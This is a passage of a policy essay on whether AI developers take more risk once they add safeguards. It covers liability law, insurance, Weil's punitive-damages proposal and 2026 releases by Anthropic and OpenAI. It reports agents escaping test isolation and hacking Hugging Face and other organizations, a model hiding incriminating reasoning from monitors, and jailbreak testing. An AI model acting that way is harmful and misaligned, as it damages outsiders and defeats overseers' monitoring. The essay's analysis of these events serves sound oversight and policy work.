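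Other bills would reduce what developers owe. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its model as safe. Third parties would have borne the cost of harm from any flaw the certifier missed. The federal RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. A patient would then have to seek compensation from the doctor.

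Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that the Senate's September hearing on AI agents ended without agreement on what to do. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If the old Congress does not pass a bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

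### What insurers cover

Insurers could charge reckless developers more, as they did with Texas oil drillers, but many are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

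Insurers worry particularly about losses that happen at the same time. Car crashes are mostly independent, so the premiums of drivers who don't crash pay for the claims of those who do. But if thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could lead all of them to claim at once.

Developers appear to hold little insurance against AI harms. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.003% of a $10 trillion harm, so a developer can learn almost nothing about the cost of a catastrophe from the premium for such cover.

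An exclusion leaves the developer to pay the claim from its own money, so it doesn't necessarily make the developer less careful. Exclusions could even raise the share of the harm to outsiders that the developer pays for. A hospital that can't insure itself against AI errors may refuse to buy a system unless the developer promises to cover patients' claims. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to insist on this.

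### A ceiling on the share of a catastrophe

A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose an AI system causes $10 trillion of harm and its developer is worth $1 trillion. Even if the developer lost all its value, its owners would bear only 10% of the harm. If the harm were $100 trillion, they would bear at most 1%.

Actual valuations are of this order. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At the higher valuation, OpenAI could pay for at most 14% of the same harm, and at the lower one about 8.5%. A developer has more to lose when investors value it more highly, but by then its system may also be able to do more damage.

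The developer can expect to bear a smaller share of the harm than the ceiling. Investigators may not be able to show which system caused the disaster, or a court may blame the user. The company might also keep much of its value because customers still need its products, or because a government that depends on those products rescues it. If the developer has a 50% chance of being blamed and would then lose 60% of its value, its expected loss is $300 billion, or 3% of the harm.

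*Both eyes open* suggests that a disaster could provoke a government backlash and an "AI winter", a period in which investment dries up across the industry. This part of a developer's losses may do little to encourage caution, because the developer would suffer it whichever company caused the disaster.

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue its developer. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the economy but would face no liability for an extinction.

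As in the worked model, bearing even a small share of a vast harm can encourage a developer to be cautious. If the $10 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and the developer would expect to lose $300 billion if it did, the risk is equivalent to a certain loss of $3 billion, which would pay for a great deal of safety work.

No accident has yet shown how much a developer would pay. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed by leading AI laboratories have not caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

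### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Courts can't collect full damages after a catastrophe that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller, related accident occurs. They would do this through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. American courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would have courts award them without either.

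Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and its developer could pay at most $1 trillion. No court could recover the other $9 trillion, which at those odds is an expected cost of $9 billion. The system also has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident that reveals the same danger. If the developer had to pay $180 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, its expected payment would also be $9 billion, and it would have a financial reason to take the full $10 trillion into account.

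The proposal depends on smaller accidents coming first. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage would never trigger the payment. Weil accepts that liability would work poorly against this kind of danger and would need support from regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

Under Weil's proposal, a developer could also lower its expected payment with a safeguard that prevents small accidents but not the catastrophe. If the safeguard cut the chance of a small accident from 5% to 1%, the expected payment would fall from $9 billion to $1.8 billion, with the catastrophe as likely as before. The developer might then speed up development. Weil would direct the largest awards at accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely, so a developer would gain less from a superficial fix. Courts would need technical evidence to identify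 these accidents, and they would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

Existing law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation, and the award in this example is 1,800 times the victim's loss. Legislatures could authorize punitive damages against developers who were not reckless, but a company ordered to pay $180 billion would challenge the award in court.

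### The nuclear precedent

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large nuclear reactors to carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its large reactors. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out.

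The Act makes payment to victims more certain. After a serious enough accident, operators give up some of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The shared contribution also gives each operator a reason to worry about carelessness at other companies' reactors, whereas an AI developer may hope to gain from a rival's accident.

But the cap also subsidizes the industry, because operators don't pay for the largest accidents they could cause. A fund of $16 billion would cover only 0.16% of a $10 trillion harm from AI. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. Six companies that each contributed $160 million would raise less than $1 billion, which any one of them might be able to pay alone.

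Congress coupled the cap on nuclear liability with a licensing system that allows a federal regulator to block a reactor from opening or shut down one already running. Capping AI developers' liability without granting a regulator similar powers would give developers less reason to be careful.

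## What AI developers did after safety gains and after harm to outsiders

In 2026, two leading AI developers held back powerful systems, added safeguards and then released them. That year, AI agents from each company also broke into the computers of organizations that had no part in the companies' tests. Judging whether any of these cases involved risk compensation requires knowing who faced the danger, which safeguard the developer added, what the developer did next, and who bore the loss.

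A release would count as compensation only if it would not have happened without the safeguard and it left outsiders more exposed than before. Outsiders gain when a developer adds a filter to a system it was about to release anyway. But if the developer releases the system because of the filter, outsiders face a danger, perhaps a small one, that they would otherwise have avoided.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

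In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model generally, because its capabilities had increased so much. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only a limited group of cyber defenders and software providers could use it, through Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the company as saying it hoped to eventually offer such models widely, but first had to develop safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine these safeguards on a less dangerous model. Willison thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

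Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the general release came less than three months later, on 9 June. Anthropic offered one new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, has some of these restrictions lifted.

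Anthropic said it made the release because the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Its *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the two versions, refers to "novel safeguards that enable us to safely release it for general use".

A company is unlikely to say more plainly than this that a safeguard led to a release. Anthropic had also named the condition in April, which makes its explanation more credible than one given only afterwards. The explanation may still be incomplete. A company with a valuable product has a reason to credit its safeguards, and commercial pressure might soon have led Anthropic to release the model anyway.

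The added danger to outsiders is harder to estimate. It could be small for cyberattacks, because when the classifiers work, Fable 5 performs about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8, which was already generally available. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards for almost any request, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks.

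Anthropic was less confident about biological and chemical weapons. It judged the catastrophic risk from new kinds of weapon to be "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". This judgement covers both developing and releasing the model. One of the main dangers is that a well-resourced state might steal the model and use it without the classifiers. That could happen even if Anthropic never released the model to the public, so only part of the increase in risk comes from the release.

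The release also exposed outsiders to a danger that filters against misuse do little to reduce. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might pursue its own aims and undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments, which could happen only if those organizations had access to the model. Anthropic rated the overall risk from such behaviour as very low. But a filter that stops criminals from using a model can lead to a wider release, which gives the model more opportunities to misbehave on its own.

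The classifiers' effect on harm depends on what the developer would have done without them. In a hypothetical example, suppose that restricted access exposes outsiders to 1 unit of expected harm a year, while general release exposes them to 100 units without the classifiers and 5 with them. If the developer would have released the model generally anyway, the classifiers cut expected harm from 100 units to 5, and there is no offset.

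If Anthropic would have kept the model restricted without the classifiers, releasing it generally with them raises the harm from 1 to 5. Equally effective classifiers on the restricted version would have reduced the harm from 1 to 0.05, so the offset is more than 500%, even though the classifiers remove 95% of the danger of a general release. Anthropic's own account is closer to this case, at least for the first few months. Later, a rival might have released something equally dangerous, and then outsiders would have gained less from Anthropic's restraint.

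### How quickly the safeguards allowed a release

Anthropic also says that it made the safeguard classifiers broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly". They were meant to catch nearly everything dangerous, along with some harmless requests. More precise filters would have taken longer to build.

Some of the burden fell on customers. The classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at launch they sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, which was frustrating for biologists with innocent questions. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks. The broad filter may have benefited outsiders, since it leaves fewer gaps than a narrow one.

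That benefit could shrink after the launch. Anthropic intends to narrow the filters as soon as it can and to admit more users to the less restricted versions. If the filters improve enough to pass harmless requests and still stop dangerous ones, outsiders lose nothing. But if the company relaxes them because nothing has gone wrong so far, outsiders lose some of the safety gain, and someone looking only at release dates would miss this because no new model came out.

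On 12 June, three days after the release began, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Outsiders were less exposed during the suspension, but this was due to the government's controls rather than the developer's restraint.

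Anthropic used the same arrangement again on 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It has since made another version generally available. On that version's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company again acknowledges that general availability "comes with risks".

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels at which the company must add stronger protections. In August 2026, the company said its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had never placed a model at this level before. OpenAI compared its response to the one in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the "High" level for biology.

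OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The company now believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework".

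The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations received the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

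OpenAI's tests give some idea of what the safeguards achieved. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra itself failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

This gain would disappear if people made nearly five times as many such attempts with the new model, or if each success did nearly five times as much damage. Either is conceivable, because Astra is much better at hacking. But the test requests are not a sample of what real attackers ask, and OpenAI has other filters that catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. The comparison is also with an older model already in use. Outsiders would have been safer still if OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards without releasing Astra.

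OpenAI monitors what its models write as they reason through a task, because this can reveal a plan to break the rules. This safeguard became less reliable with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

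OpenAI replies that Astra is less likely to break security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is better at hiding its intentions.

Astra seems to meet the first condition for compensation more clearly than the second. OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before a release, so without them the company would have had to wait or break its rules. How much longer it would have waited is unknown. Outsiders were more exposed to Astra after the release than while OpenAI was holding it back, but the company has not published an estimate of the increase.

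Rules of this kind could produce a large offset even if a company follows them. Suppose a developer releases each new model as soon as its safeguards bring the risk down to a fixed acceptable level, much like the target level in Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. Better safeguards then allow more powerful models at the same level of risk. The rule would still protect outsiders from any model that exceeded the limit, but they would gain from further progress in safety only if the developer lowered the limit or waited longer than the rule requires.

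### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company was testing several models' hacking abilities at the time. The models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network as well as Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

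OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards. This makes sense in a test of hacking ability, because a model that refuses to hack doesn't reveal how well it can. Testers can accept the danger if they trust an isolated test environment to contain it. Here that environment was the safeguard, and the riskier conduct was running models inside it with fewer protections. When the isolation failed, the danger spread to a company that had not agreed to the test.

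This resembles risk compensation, though it isn't clear that OpenAI would have run a safer test without the isolation. It might have run no test at all and known less about what its models could do. The attack shows that outsiders can face danger before any release. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but they didn't help Hugging Face because they weren't fully in use.

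Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report, and made its role public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face therefore had to deal with the attack for several days before even OpenAI knew where it came from. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has compensated Hugging Face.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the attack, the company traced the agents' behaviour to its research environment in May, more than two months before the attack. OpenAI asked METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They could therefore say less about why nobody had stopped the behaviour sooner than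 about the attack itself.

The affair also damaged OpenAI's own network, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it was costing the company millions of dollars. Whatever OpenAI may owe in law, bad publicity had already made it bear some of the cost. But a loss of $10 million, for example, would be less than a thousandth of one percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September. A loss of that size may embarrass managers without changing how the company weighs a major release.

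### Other organizations that the agents reached

Anthropic's models also attacked outsiders during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest evaluations about three months or more after they took place. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. It is not clear when Anthropic told each victim or whether it paid any of them.

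OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after the July attack and by late October had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these organizations may not have suffered damage, since unauthorized activity is not necessarily a serious breach.

The number still matters for measuring harm, because some of these organizations might never have noticed the intrusions if OpenAI had not told them. Outsiders who don't know about an intrusion can't complain, sue or warn others. Most of the information about who was in danger came from the company that created the danger. A developer that searches its records carefully will therefore appear more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

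### What the pauses cost and what ended them

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen the training meant to keep models within their instructions. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

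The table puts this pause beside the others already mentioned and a further one in September.

| What stopped in 2026 | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos-class models (April) | Dangerous capabilities | New classifiers, then release of Fable 5 in June |
| All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | US export controls | Government lifted the controls |
| Some of OpenAI's advanced training (after July) | Attack on Hugging Face | Stronger security, then a restart in stages |
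| Parts of Astra's development and release (August) | Possible Critical cyber level | New safeguards, then release in September |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | A model gained limited internet access | Stronger security, then a restart on 1 October |

Except in the case of the export controls, developers chose to stop and resumed when they judged their safeguards good enough. Restarting is not always risk compensation, however. Before July, OpenAI was already training advanced models under weaker security. If the same training resumes under stronger security, outsiders are safer than they were before the pause. But the public had no access to Mythos-class models before Fable 5, so its release exposed outsiders to a new risk. The larger runs that OpenAI had held back are an intermediate case, because they may produce more dangerous models than the earlier training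 did.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally after another containment failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that the agents could escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training after 11 days.

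OpenAI's tests also benefited outsiders directly. They revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers could have exploited to run their own code on other people's systems. The Brotli project has since released a corrected version. If OpenAI had waited 11 days without testing, it would not have found the flaw.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the company's word that its systems were safe enough for training to resume.

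Anthropic also slowed down, halting cyber evaluations by outside groups and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stopping the evaluations reduced the chance of another break-in but also meant outside experts learned less about the models in the meantime.

These decisions are evidence that developers will give up some speed after an accident, but weaker evidence that they do so because outsiders were harmed. The July attack also damaged OpenAI's own network, and a company that loses control of its agents has reason to worry about its secrets and its staff's work. In the worked model, a fall in speed could come from a rise in D₁ or in sD₂, and a pause alone isn't enough to determine which. An incident that hurt only outsiders and attracted little publicity would be more informative.

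Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is evidence of restraint, since the company gave up or postponed the income from a new product. But a company that holds back a model because it failed a safety test can still release one that passes, so this kind of restraint does not rule out risk compensation later.

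### Promises to slow down and reasons not to

In February 2026, before any of this happened, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

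One argument for this change is that a pause may do little for the public if a less careful rival is close behind. But the change leaves outsiders with the least protection when competition is most intense, which is also when a company has the strongest incentive to cut corners. A new safeguard might then produce little offset, but as in the worked model, this wouldn't show that the company was being cautious.

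But two months later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. The two decisions are consistent, because the dropped pledge concerned development and the company went on developing more powerful models. It may also have believed that it had the necessary lead. Its conduct in April was more cautious than its new policy required, and the policy doesn't require it to be as cautious next time.

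In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei was asking companies to slow down together, so the release wasn't necessarily hypocritical, but his call is weak evidence that Anthropic had slowed its own releases.

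Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Coordination would add little if each company reliably delayed its dangerous models, but a company's decision about when a model is safe enough depends on its own share of the losses, and Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision.

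### What would show that a safeguard brought a release forward

In 2024, Philip Trammell suggested that training on human feedback had made some laboratories more willing to release powerful models. The pattern of 2026 fits his suggestion, but the newer cases don't confirm it. He distinguishes this from the possibility that the method helped laboratories build more capable systems. The method could also lead a company to release a chatbot sooner by making it more useful, since the company gains more from selling a product people like. A release counts as risk compensation only if it happens because the system seems safer.

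Comparing laboratories that adopted the method at different times would not be enough to tell these explanations apart. Laboratories might adopt it when they were already preparing to launch a product, just as drivers might buckle up because the roads were dangerous.

Fable 5's classifiers are a cleaner test in one respect, because they make the product slightly worse for customers, who sometimes get an answer from a weaker model. Greater usefulness therefore can't explain why the release followed the classifiers. The remaining explanation is that the classifiers reduced the danger, or at least the blame Anthropic expected if something went wrong.

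A proper test would require a developer's staff to record their plans before they knew how well a new safeguard worked. They would write down when, to whom and with which functions they would release the model without the safeguard, and what they would do if it worked well, badly or somewhere in between. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could keep the record so that nobody could revise the plans later. After the release, the evaluators could count users, successful misuse attempts and intrusions into other organizations' systems.

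Suppose a developer plans to release a model in one year and replace it a year after that. Without a safeguard, the model would do 10 units of harm to outsiders in each month of use, for a total of 120. A new safeguard halves the monthly harm, so the total would fall to 60 if the release date stayed the same. Instead, the developer releases the model six months early, and outsiders suffer 5 units a month for 18 months, a total of 90. Half of the expected reduction is lost, so the offset is 50%. If the developer had always planned to release the model after six months, the harm would still be 90 units but the offset would be zero, so an observer has to know the original release date to tell the two cases apart.
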